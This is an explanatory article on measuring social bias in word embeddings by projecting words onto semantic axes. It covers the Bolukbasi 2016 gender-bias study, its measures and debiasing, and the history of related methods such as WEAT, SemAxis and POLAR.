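# Measuring bias in word embeddings by projection onto semantic axes

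## How can a direction between words measure an association?

Projection onto a semantic axis measures how far a word leans towards one of two opposed ideas, such as female and male or rich and poor, in a body of text. It uses a word embedding, which is a table or model that represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) learned from the words that appear near it. An analyst subtracts the vector for one idea from the vector for its opposite to get a direction, then computes how far any other word's vector points in that direction. Computer scientists and sociologists have used this method to study associations with gender, race and class in large collections of text. Interpreting the result is harder than calculating it, and depends on how the vectors were learned.

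### Vectors from neighbouring words

Word embeddings are based on an idea that linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed in the 1950s, that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with the word *ongchoi*. Someone who reads about ongchoi with garlic, ongchoi on rice and ongchoi leaves in a salty sauce, and who has seen spinach and chard in similar phrases, will guess that it is a leafy green.

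The simplest way to put this into numbers is to count how often other words appear near a given word. In Wikipedia text, *data* appears near *digital* 1,683 times, *computer* 1,670 times and *pie* 5 times, while *pie* appears near *cherry* 442 times and the other two hardly ever do. A word's vector is the list of its counts in a fixed order. These vectors are unwieldy because they have one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and most entries are zero.

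*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) made the word2vec software possible. Word2vec uses prediction instead of counting and produces much shorter vectors, often of 300 numbers. Its CBOW ("continuous bag of words") version predicts a word from its neighbours, while its skip-gram version predicts the neighbours from the word.

A common form of skip-gram training starts by giving every word two random vectors, one for its role as the word in focus and one for its role as a neighbour. The program then runs through the text. When it reaches "apricot jam", it takes *apricot* as the word in focus and *jam* as a true neighbour, and draws a few random words, say *matrix* and *Tolstoy*, as false ones. For a focus vector w and a neighbour vector c, the estimated probability that the neighbour is real is

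P = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · w))

where c · w, the dot product, is a number that grows as the two vectors come to point the same way. Each step shifts the vectors slightly, so that the estimate rises for *jam* and falls for *matrix* and *Tolstoy*. Nobody needs the predictions afterwards. The vectors are the product.

GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) goes back to counting how often each pair of words occurs together in the whole corpus. It then fits the vectors so that the dot product of a word and a neighbour, plus a correction term for each, comes close to the logarithm of their count. Word2vec and GloVe are static embeddings, with one fixed vector per word. Contextual embeddings, from models such as BERT, give a word a new vector in every sentence and need a different treatment.

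Two words can end up close together without ever appearing together, if they appear in similar contexts. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018) gives the example of *doctor* and *lawyer*. If both appear near *work* and *job*, training pulls both towards the same neighbour vectors, and so towards each other. The analyst chooses how many surrounding words count as context, and this choice changes the result. Jurafsky and Martin report that the nearest words to *Hogwarts* were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale, with two words of context on each side, but *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy* with five.

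### Length, dot product and cosine

To compute the dot product of two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results: a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … The length of a vector, written |a|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dot products alone make a poor measure of similarity, because they grow with length, and in count vectors frequent words are longer simply because they have more neighbours of every kind. Dividing by both lengths removes the problem:

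cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If each word's vector counts how often it occurs near *pie*, *data* and *computer*, *information* has a cosine of 0.996 with *digital* and 0.018 with *cherry*. Counts are never negative, so the cosine of two count vectors can't be negative either. Word2vec and GloVe vectors have negative entries, so their cosines can range from −1 to 1.

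### Subtracting one word from another

Research on analogies moved from comparing words by similarity to comparing the directions between them. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took vectors from a recurrent neural network, an earlier kind of language model, and found that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector. For example, the difference between *woman* and *man* resembles the difference between *queen* and *king*. An analogy question can therefore be answered by computing king − man + woman and finding the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result, which is *queen*. On 8,000 grammatical questions (*good* is to *better* as *rough* is to what?), their best vectors got almost 40% right, while guessing gets a small fraction of one percent. GloVe later reached 75% on a different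 set of 19,544 questions.

It is not obvious why subtraction should isolate a piece of meaning. Pennington and colleagues explain it with *ice* and *steam*. In a corpus of six billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*. For *gas* the ratio is 0.085, which makes it about twelve times as likely near *steam*. *Water* goes with both and has a ratio of 1.36; *fashion* goes with neither and has 0.96. Because GloVe matches dot products to logarithms of counts, subtracting the equation for *steam* from the equation for *ice* gives, for any neighbouring word k,

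(ice − steam) · k ≈ log [ P(k near ice) / P(k near steam) ]

The result is positive for *solid*, negative for *gas* and close to zero for both *water* and *fashion*. So the difference vector compares the contexts of two words. An axis score is similar to the left-hand side, but analysts normally use a word's ordinary vector instead of its neighbour vector and divide by the vectors' lengths.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why many word pairs should differ by the same vector. It treats a word as a set of two-way attributes, such as feminine or masculine, royal or not, and noun or adjective. If each attribute affects the surrounding words independently of the others, the attributes' effects on co-occurrence multiply and their logarithms add. Two words that differ only in gender then differ by the same vector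 whether or not they are royal. Real words don't fit this model exactly (*bank*, for example, has several unrelated meanings), but in simulations the pattern persisted despite added noise and the random removal of 85% of the words.

If the theory is right, sentences that contain both *king* and *queen* should hardly matter. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, had already trained word2vec without such sentences. They started with a web corpus of roughly 100 million sentences and deleted every sentence that contained both members of a pair in a given relation. For family pairs, which include *king* and *queen*, this removed about 450,000 sentences, but accuracy on the family analogies fell only from 91.1% to 85.0%. When they deleted every sentence that contained any two words from the family list, accuracy fell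 to 69.8%. Most of the signal must therefore come from the contexts in which the male and female words appear separately.

The arrows between words in analogous pairs are less parallel than the popular picture suggests. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that standard analogy code excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. When they removed this restriction, accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the result often lands nearest to one of those three words, as king − man + woman does to *king*. The restriction has misled people about bias in particular. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the unrestricted program returns *doctor*, which the standard code rules out.

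Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, directly measured the difference vectors between paired words for forty relations with fifty word pairs each. Difference vectors from the same relation generally had small, positive cosines with one another. A good part of the success on analogy tests came from the closeness of the words in each pair, such as *Paris* and *France*, regardless of the direction between them. But there was also a real regularity, since correct pairs gave more nearly parallel differences than the same words shuffled into wrong pairs.

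This affects measurements of association less than it affects analogies. Projecting words onto an axis doesn't involve searching for a best answer, so no words have to be excluded from the search. It also doesn't depend on pairing words correctly, because the average of woman − man and queen − king equals the average of the female words minus the average of the male words, however they are paired. The method only requires the two groups of words to have different average positions, though that difference may reflect more than gender.

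### The axis and the score

Two contrasting sets of words, called pole words, define a semantic axis. Papers also call them seeds, anchors or base pairs. Each set can be a single word. The axis is the average vector of one set minus the average vector of the other. A word's axis score is its position along the axis, usually the cosine between the word's vector and the axis.

An invented example with two dimensions instead of 300 shows the whole calculation:

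- she = (0.6, 0.8)
- he = (−0.6, 0.8)
- nurse = (0.28, 0.96)

The vectors for *she*, *he* and *nurse* each have length 1. The axis, *she* − *he*, is (1.2, 0). The subtraction cancels the pronouns' shared second coordinate, 0.8, which might represent what they have in common as short words for a person. The dot product of *nurse* with the axis is 0.28 × 1.2 + 0.96 × 0 = 0.336. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors, 1 and 1.2, gives a score of 0.28.

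Subtracting cosines gives the same number. The cosine of *nurse* with *she* is 0.936 and with *he* is 0.6, and their difference is again 0.336. When the word and the two poles have length 1, the axis score is always this difference divided by the length of the axis. In the example, *nurse* is fairly similar to *he* but more similar to *she*.

A positive score means that the word lies nearer to the first pole in the subtraction, and a negative score means that it lies nearer to the second. The sign depends on the order chosen for the subtraction, so *nurse* would score −0.28 on he − she. As Kozlowski and colleagues describe it, every context that *nurse* shares with *she*, *her* or *woman* moves it towards the feminine end, and every context that *engineer* shares with *his*, *him* or *man* moves it towards the masculine end. The score does not give the proportion of nurses who are women,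 or show what any writer thinks of nurses. It also cannot separate meaning from stereotype, since *mother* should also score high on she − he because mothers are female.

A score of zero is easy to misread because it can mean either a strong tie to both poles or a tie to neither, as with *water* and *fashion*. In the example, a word at (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.8 with each pronoun and a word at (0, −1) has a cosine of −0.8 with each, but both words score zero.

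Small scores also warrant some caution. Word2vec starts from random vectors, so two runs on the same text can give different results. A few documents can also change the results. Jurafsky and Martin advise training several embeddings on resampled documents and averaging the results.

### Osgood's scales

In the 1950s, before word embeddings existed, the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to place concepts between opposites. Their method, the semantic differential, gives a respondent a concept and a series of scales with opposed words at the ends. *The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) shows a form for the word *love*, with scales such as rivalry–friendship and mind–heart. The respondent ticks one of seven spaces on each scale. A tick near an end marks a strong relation to that end, and a tick near the middle marks no clear relation.

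Osgood's group then used a statistical technique called factor analysis to find scales whose ratings rose and fell together. The same three factors kept appearing in ratings of words, paintings, sculptures and sonar signals: evaluation (how good or pleasant a thing is), potency (how much power it has) and activity (how much energy it has). Psychologists now tend to call them valence, dominance and arousal. A concept's ratings on the three factors place it at a point in three-dimensional space, and Jurafsky and Martin consider this the first appearance of the idea behind word vectors.

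The factors were not always independent. When people judged political concepts, the ones they rated as good also tended to be rated as active and potent. Axes in an embedding can overlap in the same way, so that two axes with different names partly measure the same thing. The bigger difference from the survey is that Osgood's respondents answered a question about a concept, while an axis score summarises how a word was used by many writers who were never asked such a question.

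### What "bias" can mean

Researchers use *bias* to mean a statistical association, a stereotype and unfair treatment, sometimes in the same paper. An axis score by itself shows only the association, which is that a word lies nearer to one pole than to the other. *Queen* is biased in this sense on the she − he axis, but this doesn't need correcting because being female is part of the word's meaning.

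A stereotype is a belief that people hold about a group. Psychologists look for stereotypes with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into categories and treats faster sorting as a sign that they associate two ideas. Participants in the United States linked male names more with mathematics and female names more with the arts. Caliskan and colleagues found the same pattern in GloVe vectors in 2017, using cosines in place of reaction times. This is good evidence that text carries stereotypes, but not every association is a stereotype, and people have to judge which ones are. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues built a gender direction from differences between word vectors and asked crowd workers to make this judgment. Their instructions gave king–man and queen–woman as an appropriate analogy and doctor–man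 and nurse–woman as a stereotype, although both reflect gender differences in the vectors.

Jurafsky and Martin describe a hiring search that ranks documents lower when they contain women's names. This would be an allocational harm, in which a system distributes jobs or credit unfairly. They also recognise representational harm, in which a system demeans or ignores a group. Their example is that African-American names lie closer to unpleasant words in GloVe than European-American names do, and they count this as a harm even before a system uses the vectors to make a decision. Under a narrower definition, which limits *harm* to what a system does to someone, such associations are at most a warning sign.

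## How did Bolukbasi and colleagues measure gender bias in 2016?

Schmidt described gender bias in word embeddings, and a way to remove it, in a 2015 blog post. Bolukbasi and colleagues added ways to measure the bias in a single word, in a whole embedding and in the similarity between two words. Their paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, became one of the ten most cited papers from NeurIPS 2016, a leading machine-learning conference.

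Bolukbasi and colleagues used word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles, which represent each of three million words and phrases with 300 numbers. From the 50,000 most frequent entries, they kept the 26,377 that contained only lower-case letters and were shorter than 20 characters. They scaled each vector to length 1, so that the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine similarity.

Counting word pairs would have misled Bolukbasi and colleagues, presumably because writers mention gender when it is unexpected. The phrase *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse*, and *female quarterback* is far more frequent than *male quarterback*, so nurses would look more male than quarterbacks. The vector for *nurse* is still closer to *female* than to *male*, because training draws on all the contexts in which the words appear.

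Bolukbasi and colleagues call a word gender-specific if gender is part of its definition, as with *sister* or *businesswoman*, and gender-neutral otherwise. They look for bias in gender-neutral words that lie closer to one gender than to the other.

### Occupations between she and he

In their first test, they projected occupations onto the axis she − he. They preferred the pronouns to *woman* and *man* because pronouns are common and have few other meanings, while *man* can also mean humankind. The occupations furthest towards *she* were homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian, and those furthest towards *he* were maestro, skipper, protege and philosopher.

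Ten crowd workers in the United States then judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The researchers asked about stereotypes rather than the workers' own biases because people agree more about stereotypes and may be more comfortable discussing them. The axis scores and the ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical rankings). The researchers call this a strong correlation, though 0.51 would more usually be called moderate. They don't explain how they converted the three possible answers to a scale from 0 to 10.

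The researchers repeated the projection with GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl, and the two sets of occupation scores had a correlation of 0.81, so the ordering isn't specific to Google News or word2vec. But this correlation was much higher than the one between the first embedding's scores and the crowd's ratings. Noise in the ratings, with only ten people per word, probably explains part of this gap. Another part could come from something both embeddings capture that people don't regard as a gender stereotype.

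The same calculation works with other poles. On the axis minorities − whites, the occupations nearest *whites* included parliamentarian, legislator and lawyer, and those nearest *minorities* were butler, footballer, socialite and crooner. Bolukbasi and colleagues saw a strong racial stereotype in these results but did not check the scores against human ratings.

### One direction from ten pairs

An axis built from a single pair of pole words picks up the peculiarities of those words. *Man* can also be an exclamation or a verb, and lawmakers can *grandfather* a regulation, but *grandmother* has no such use. To average out these peculiarities, Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs: three of pronouns (she–he, her–his and herself–himself), two of family words (mother–father and daughter–son), one of first names (Mary–John) and four of general words for the sexes (woman–man, girl–boy, gal–guy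 and female–male). Researchers later studied how much the choice of pairs matters.

Bolukbasi and colleagues first tested each gendered word pair, such as she–he, on words suggested by crowd workers. Some of these words were female or male by definition, such as *waitress* and *menswear*, and others by stereotype, such as *sewing* and *football*. For each list they kept the 50 most frequent female and 50 most frequent male suggestions. They classified a word as female if it lay closer to the pair's female member. With she–he, they correctly classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones, against 50% by guessing. The lowest figure was 75%, for Mary–John on definitional words and for female–male on stereotypical ones. The pairs reflect gender as people understand it, but they reflect stereotype about as much as definition.

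The researchers then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the ten difference vectors. The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The first component would account for all the variation if all ten pairs differed by the same vector, while each component would account for roughly a tenth if the differences had nothing in common.

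The first component accounted for most of the variation, far more than any other. When the researchers ran the same analysis on ten random vectors of 300 numbers each and averaged the results over 1,000 draws, the share of variation declined only gradually from one component to the next. They therefore took the first component as the gender direction, g.

PCA software normally begins by subtracting the average of the vectors. Applied to the differences between paired words, that step would remove the shared direction the researchers wanted to find. For example, if two pairs have the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), their average is (1, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2), so the first component becomes (0, 1), the direction in which the pairs differ. The developers of Responsibly, a software package that re-implements the paper's methods, note that the original code avoids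 this by measuring each word from the midpoint of its pair. *She* then contributes half of she − he, and *he* contributes the same vector with the opposite sign. Their average is already zero, so subtracting it leaves the shared direction intact. The paper's formal description of the algorithm matches the code, although an earlier passage mentions only the components of the differences.

Later work suggests that the first component holds about half of the variation. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) estimated that it holds about 48% and that the first five components together hold nearly 80%. The Responsibly toolkit stops with an error if the first component holds less than 50%. In a replication described in the poster *Visualizing the Debiasing of a Word Embedding*, students at Carleton College found that the top two components together held about 70%.

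Random vectors are also a weak baseline. She–he, her–his and herself–himself are forms of the same two pronouns, so their vector differences would resemble one another even if nouns had no common gender direction. A harder test would use word pairs that are just as closely related to one another but have nothing to do with gender.

The zero point of g is not a natural midpoint either. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the word *male* falls on the female side, though not as far along as *female*. They speculated that phrases such as *male nurse* might be the reason.

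### A single number for the embedding

To summarise bias across many words, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined direct bias. For a list N of words that ought to be gender-neutral,

DirectBias = (1 / |N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

where |N| is the number of words in the list and the sum runs over every word w in it. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, DirectBias is the average size of the axis scores. With c = 0, a word counts as 1 if it has any overlap with g, however small, and as 0 only if it has none. The researchers suggest this setting for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. It can hardly distinguish one ordinary embedding from another, though, because almost no word has a score of exactly zero. A larger exponent is more lenient. With c = 2, a score of 0.1 contributes only 0.01.

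For 327 occupations and c = 1, DirectBias was 0.08. The Responsibly toolkit gives 0.073 for the Google News vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the 0.08 as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component, but they gave no baseline. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2 / 300π), or 0.046. This suggests that 0.08 is less than twice what chance would produce, though the comparison is rough because word vectors are less evenly spread than random ones. The agreement with the crowd's ratings is better evidence of gender bias than the DirectBias score.

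The absolute value also removes the sign of each word's score, which shows the gender the word is associated with. Suppose that every occupation in one embedding scores 0.08 towards men, while in another embedding half the occupations score 0.08 towards men and the other half 0.08 towards women. DirectBias is the same for both. It would also stay the same if every stereotype were reversed, with nurses at the male end and architects at the female end. To find out which occupations are associated with which gender, an analyst has to check the individual scores.

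The measure is still in use. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, applied it alongside an analogy test in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2025).

### Softball and the receptionist

Gender can also affect how close two gender-neutral words are. When Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto the axis softball − football, the five occupations closest to the *softball* end were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Unlike pitchers, receptionists have no obvious link with softball. The researchers suspected that *receptionist* and *softball* were close because both words are associated with women, and they called this indirect bias.

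To measure it, they split each word vector into a part along the gender direction and a remainder, w⊥ = w − (w · g)g. They then asked how much of the similarity between two words disappears when only the remainders count:

β(w, v) = [ w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (|w⊥| |v⊥|) ] / (w · v)

The fraction inside the brackets is the cosine between the two remainders. A β of 0 means removing gender leaves the similarity unchanged, and a β of 1 means no similarity is left.

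In an invented three-dimensional example, let the gender direction be g = (1, 0, 0) and let two words have the vectors w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), both of length 1.

- The original similarity is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.48 + 0 × 0.64 = 0.744.
- The remainders are (0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.48, 0.64). Each has length 0.8, and their dot product is 0.384.
- The cosine between the remainders is 0.384 / 0.64 = 0.6.
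- β is therefore (0.744 − 0.6) / 0.744, or about 0.19.

The gender coordinates contribute 0.36 of the original similarity of 0.744, or almost half. β is much lower because the formula rescales the remainders to length 1, which raises their similarity. β is negative when two words become more similar after their gender components are removed.

With *softball*, β was 67% for *receptionist*, 35% for *waitress*, 29% for *registered nurse*, 20% for *bookkeeper* and −1% for *pitcher*. With *football*, it was 42% for *maestro*, 31% for *businessman* and 2% for *footballer*. The low values for the players and higher values for the other occupations are what one would expect if the formula worked. But β is a proportion, so it can be high even when the similarity is very small. The researchers also had no independent way to check how much of any similarity comes from gender.

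### The analogies

The paper is best known for its analogies, which came from two procedures. The standard one takes three words of an analogy and finds the fourth. The other, which Bolukbasi and colleagues designed for the study, takes only *she* and *he* and looks for pairs of words x and y that differ in the same direction. It scores each pair by the cosine between she − he and x − y, but only considers pairs at most a distance of 1 apart, which for vectors of length 1 means an angle of at most 60 degrees. Without this limit, the program finds strongly gendered words rather than counterparts. When the researchers looked for the best female partner for each word, they nearly always got *her*.

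Ten crowd workers judged whether each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. According to the paper, 72 pairs, such as queen–king, received at least five votes as appropriate, and 29, such as sewing–carpentry, received at least five as stereotyped. But in the published list of votes, 38 pairs have five or more votes for stereotype and 29 have six or more, which suggests that the threshold for the second figure was six.

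The votes are not very precise. The doctor–nurse example in the instructions may partly explain why all ten workers called midwife–doctor a stereotype and nine called nurse–surgeon one. In a second list, generated after the researchers tried to remove the bias, eight of ten workers accepted suitor–takeover bid as an appropriate gender analogy. Eight also accepted ma–na, and seven called it a stereotype.

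The analogy in the title was not among the 150 pairs. As Nissim and colleagues point out, it came from the standard puzzle method, which excludes the words in the question as possible answers. Without that restriction, the answer is *computer programmer*, not *homemaker*. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge the restriction in an appendix.

Their own pair-finding method could not have produced the title analogy either, because *computer programmer* is the 57,255th most frequent entry and they drew their vocabulary from the top 50,000. With a larger vocabulary, the pair formula returns *schoolteacher*. In *Replicating 'Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemakers?'*, Ellis, Polanco and colleagues also found that *schoolteacher* was the best partner for *homemaker* in the filtered vocabulary, and that this pair ranked only 774th.

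The pair method also can never return *doctor–doctor*, because the difference between a word and itself is zero and has no direction. Its results depend on the distance limit and the vocabulary size. Nissim and colleagues used the formula to find the female counterpart of *doctor*, given *man* and *woman*. With a 50,000-word vocabulary, the answer was *doctors* at a distance limit of 0.8, *nurse* at 0.9, *midwife* at the original 1.0 and *woman* at 1.2. With 100,000 words, it was *gynecologist* at all four limits. They still consider this method less open to subjective choices than the puzzle, in which the analyst also picks the profession.

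Another case they examined shows how easily an analyst can find bias by looking for it. In 2019 Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but they had accidentally run the query in reverse. Their actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected the mistake in later versions of their paper.

The objection undermines the analogy in the paper's title and others of the same form, such as "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse". It affects the count of 29 less, because those pairs do differ roughly along she − he. But we can't tell from the list how many words have no gendered counterpart, and the total depends on the distance limit and the vocabulary. The objection doesn't affect the occupation scores, the gender direction, DirectBias or β, because none of them relies on analogies.

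### Removing the direction

After finding a gender direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove it. Their main method, hard debiasing, needs a list of gender-specific words to leave alone. They chose 218 by hand with the help of dictionary definitions, then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 across the full three million entries. Some of their manual choices are debatable. They included *beard*, *diva* and *feminism* but classed clothing as gender-neutral.

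The first step, neutralise, removes the component along g from every gender-neutral word's vector and rescales the result to length 1. In the invented example above, w becomes (0, 1, 0) and v becomes (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is now 0.6, so β is the share of the two words' original similarity that neutralising both removes.

The second step, equalise, works on pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*. It gives both words the same vector apart from gender and places them at equal distances on either side of zero along g. A neutralised word such as *babysit* is then equally close to both. The pair also loses differences worth keeping, such as the legal sense of *grandfather*. A gentler version of the method preserved more of the original distances but removed less of the bias.

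After hard debiasing, the share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 fell from 19% to 6%. Scores on two word-similarity tests and one analogy test changed by less than half a point. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from *nurse* to *physician*. This comparison is still somewhat informative despite the objection to analogies, because the code excluded *doctor* both times and *nurse* ranked above *physician* only before debiasing.

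The results on the softball axis were more mixed. The five occupations nearest to *softball* no longer included *receptionist* and *waitress*, and now included *infielder* and *major leaguer*. But they still included *bookkeeper*, and *investigator* was a new entry. At the other end, *cleric*, *vice chancellor* and *lecturer* ranked directly behind *footballer*, though they have little to do with football.

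DirectBias can't be used to judge whether debiasing works, because the debiasing method deletes the component that DirectBias measures. In Responsibly, this deletion alone lowers DirectBias from 0.073 to about two billionths. Kresin and colleagues therefore added the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares average cosines between sets of words. When they removed the first component from GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors, DirectBias fell close to zero in all three. The WEAT score fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as they removed more components.

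Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) give a more favourable account of debiasing in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. They prove that for a broad class of embeddings, removing the bias direction is equivalent, under certain conditions, to training on an unbiased corpus. They also prove that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, so a WEAT score that remains after debiasing may be partly an artefact of the test. But Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found other evidence of remaining bias, since words that had leaned towards the same gender still clustered together after debiasing.

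## Is it one method or many? The versions published from 2003 to 2022

Most published methods for placing a word between two poles use nearly the same arithmetic, which subtracts the word's similarity to one set of pole words from its similarity to the opposite set. Since 2003, researchers have given this calculation at least half a dozen names, often without mentioning earlier versions. The versions differ in a few steps, and some of these differences can change which words rank highest.

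### Praise and criticism

In 2003, ten years before word2vec, Turney and Littman's *Measuring Praise and Criticism* applied the idea to tell favourable words from unfavourable ones. It used seven positive words (good, nice, excellent, positive, fortunate, correct, superior) and seven negative ones (bad, nasty, poor, negative, unfortunate, wrong, inferior). A word's score was the sum of its associations with the positive words minus the sum of its associations with the negative ones.

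They tried two measures of association. One relied on AltaVista, a search engine that could find pages where two words stood within ten words of each other. With *good* and *bad* as the only pole words, the score of a word w would be

log₂ [ hits(w near good) × hits(bad) / ( hits(w near bad) × hits(good) ) ]

The hits for *good* and *bad* alone correct for *good* being about three times as common on the web, which would otherwise have made most words look favourable. Scoring 3,596 words took 50,344 queries and about 70 hours, because the researchers paused for five seconds between queries as a courtesy to AltaVista. The method classified 82.8% of the words correctly, and more than 95% of the half with the strongest scores.

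The other measure came from latent semantic analysis (LSA), which compresses a table of words and documents into a short vector for each word, here 300 numbers long. Turney and Littman measured the association between two words by the cosine between their vectors. LSA vectors are a static embedding, so this is the association difference that later papers use, except that Turney and Littman added up the seven cosines for each pole and later researchers average them. LSA classified 65% of the words correctly, while calling every word negative would have scored 55%. But LSA was trained on only ten million words of text, compared with roughly a hundred billion for AltaVista. Counting nearby words in the same small corpus classified 61% correctly.

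Turney and Littman also found that accuracy depends on the choice of pole words. It fell sharply with both measures when they replaced each of the fourteen with a word of similar frequency and the same label in a standard lexicon, such as *right* for *good* and *pick* for *poor*. Ratings from twenty-five people suggested that the meanings of the replacements depended more on context than those of the original words. For example, *pick* is negative in "pick on your brother" but hardly anywhere else.

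They took the idea of a scale between opposites from Osgood, but used only his evaluation factor. They suggested extending the method to other contrasts such as strong and weak, which differs from good and bad, since *abominable* is strong and negative while *delicate* is weak and positive. They mention that Kamps and Marx had already compared words with *good* and *bad* in 2002, using distances in WordNet, a hand-built database of relations between words.

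### From professors' reviews to the WEAT

Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews from ratemyprofessors.com, subtracted *he* from *she*, and took the cosine of every word with the result. *Jerk* leaned strongly towards *he*, and *ditzy*, *feminist* and *goddess* towards *she*. Schmidt then put several words at each pole and combined the gender axis with a good–bad axis to find the words that students use to praise or criticise women and men. The code lists *herself* among both the male and female words, presumably by mistake, but the two entries almost cancel out.

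Schmidt also removed the directions he − she and man − woman from every word, including the pronouns. *Guy* rose from the 1,826th most similar word to *she* to roughly the sixth. When words that had leaned male were then matched with words that had leaned female, 377 pairs were each other's closest match, including *genius* and *goddess*, and *surgeon* and *nurse*.

Within days, the linguistics blog Language Log recommended Schmidt's post in *Bookworm on vector space models* (2015). In July 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues credited Schmidt with identifying the bias independently and called his approach similar to theirs but simpler. Unlike his, their method left gender-specific words such as *sister* unchanged. Their analogies, like Schmidt's pairs, included *nurse* and *surgeon*.

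Caliskan and colleagues followed with a preprint in August 2016 and published it in *Science* in 2017. They cited Bolukbasi's team but argued more broadly that embeddings pick up "the entire spectrum of human biases reflected in language", in a passage Schmidt later quoted on his blog. To show this, they designed the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), modelled on the Implicit Association Test.

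The WEAT compares two groups of words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, using two sets of pole words, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each word w in X or Y first gets an association difference:

s(w) = mean of cos(w, p) over the first pole − mean of cos(w, n) over the second pole

The effect size then compares the groups:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

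To test whether chance could explain the result, the researchers repeatedly redivided the words into two groups of the original sizes and counted how often the difference between the groups was at least as large as the one they had observed.

The effect size, d, measures how cleanly two groups of words separate, not how strongly the words lean. Suppose two flowers have association differences of 0.3 and 0.1, and two insects have −0.1 and −0.3. The group means differ by 0.4 and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.22, so dividing the first by the second gives a d of about 1.8. If all four values were ten times smaller, d would still be about 1.8.

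Caliskan and colleagues also scored single words, such as occupations, by dividing s(w) by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the pole words.

### Four preprints in eight months

Between November 2017 and June 2018, four teams posted papers that used the same basic calculation for different purposes.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, studied how stereotypes in American text had changed. They cited Bolukbasi's and Caliskan's teams, but not Schmidt or Turney and Littman. They claimed to be the first to study changes over time, but made no such claim for their formula, and wrote that "many such metrics are reasonable".

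Grand, Blank and colleagues released *Semantic Projection* three months later, in 2018, and published the final version in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2022. These cognitive scientists wanted to know whether an embedding contains common knowledge, such as which animals are large or dangerous. They presented projection between opposites as a new solution, though they cited a 1995 paper by Kozima and Ito in connection with subtracting opposites. They also cited Caliskan's team for its findings on social bias. They did not cite Bolukbasi's team or Osgood, even though they asked people to rate things on scales between opposites, much as Osgood had.

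In March 2018 Kozlowski and colleagues gave the fullest account of earlier work. They described their technique as "closely related" to that of Caliskan's and Bolukbasi's teams, discussed Garg's four-month-old preprint, and compared the method with Osgood's at some length. Their only claim to priority was that they were the first to demonstrate the value of word embeddings for sociology. They also disagreed with Bolukbasi's team about what the scores are for, arguing that sociologists rarely have reason to remove bias from an embedding because the bias is part of the culture they study.

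In *SemAxis*, An, Kwak and Ahn (2018) wanted to compare how online communities use words. They acknowledged that the idea of projecting a word onto a semantic axis "is not new", but didn't say whose idea it was. Their reference list includes an earlier paper by Turney on classifying reviews, but none of the work by Schmidt, Osgood or the teams of Bolukbasi, Caliskan, Garg, Grand and Kozlowski. The new contribution they claimed was evidence that the method can build good word lists for a particular community. In one test, they scored words from the General Inquirer lexicon between good and bad. Turney and Littman had drawn their 3,596 test words from the same lexicon.

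In 2020, Mathew and colleagues described POLAR as "the first to apply the idea of semantic differentials" to word embeddings, while citing SemAxis as related work. The claim is wrong as worded. Kozlowski's team had drawn the comparison with Osgood two years earlier, and Turney and Littman had started from Osgood's evaluation scale and applied it to LSA vectors in 2003. POLAR's novelty is that it rebuilds a word's vector from many axes at once, rather than projecting the word onto each axis separately.

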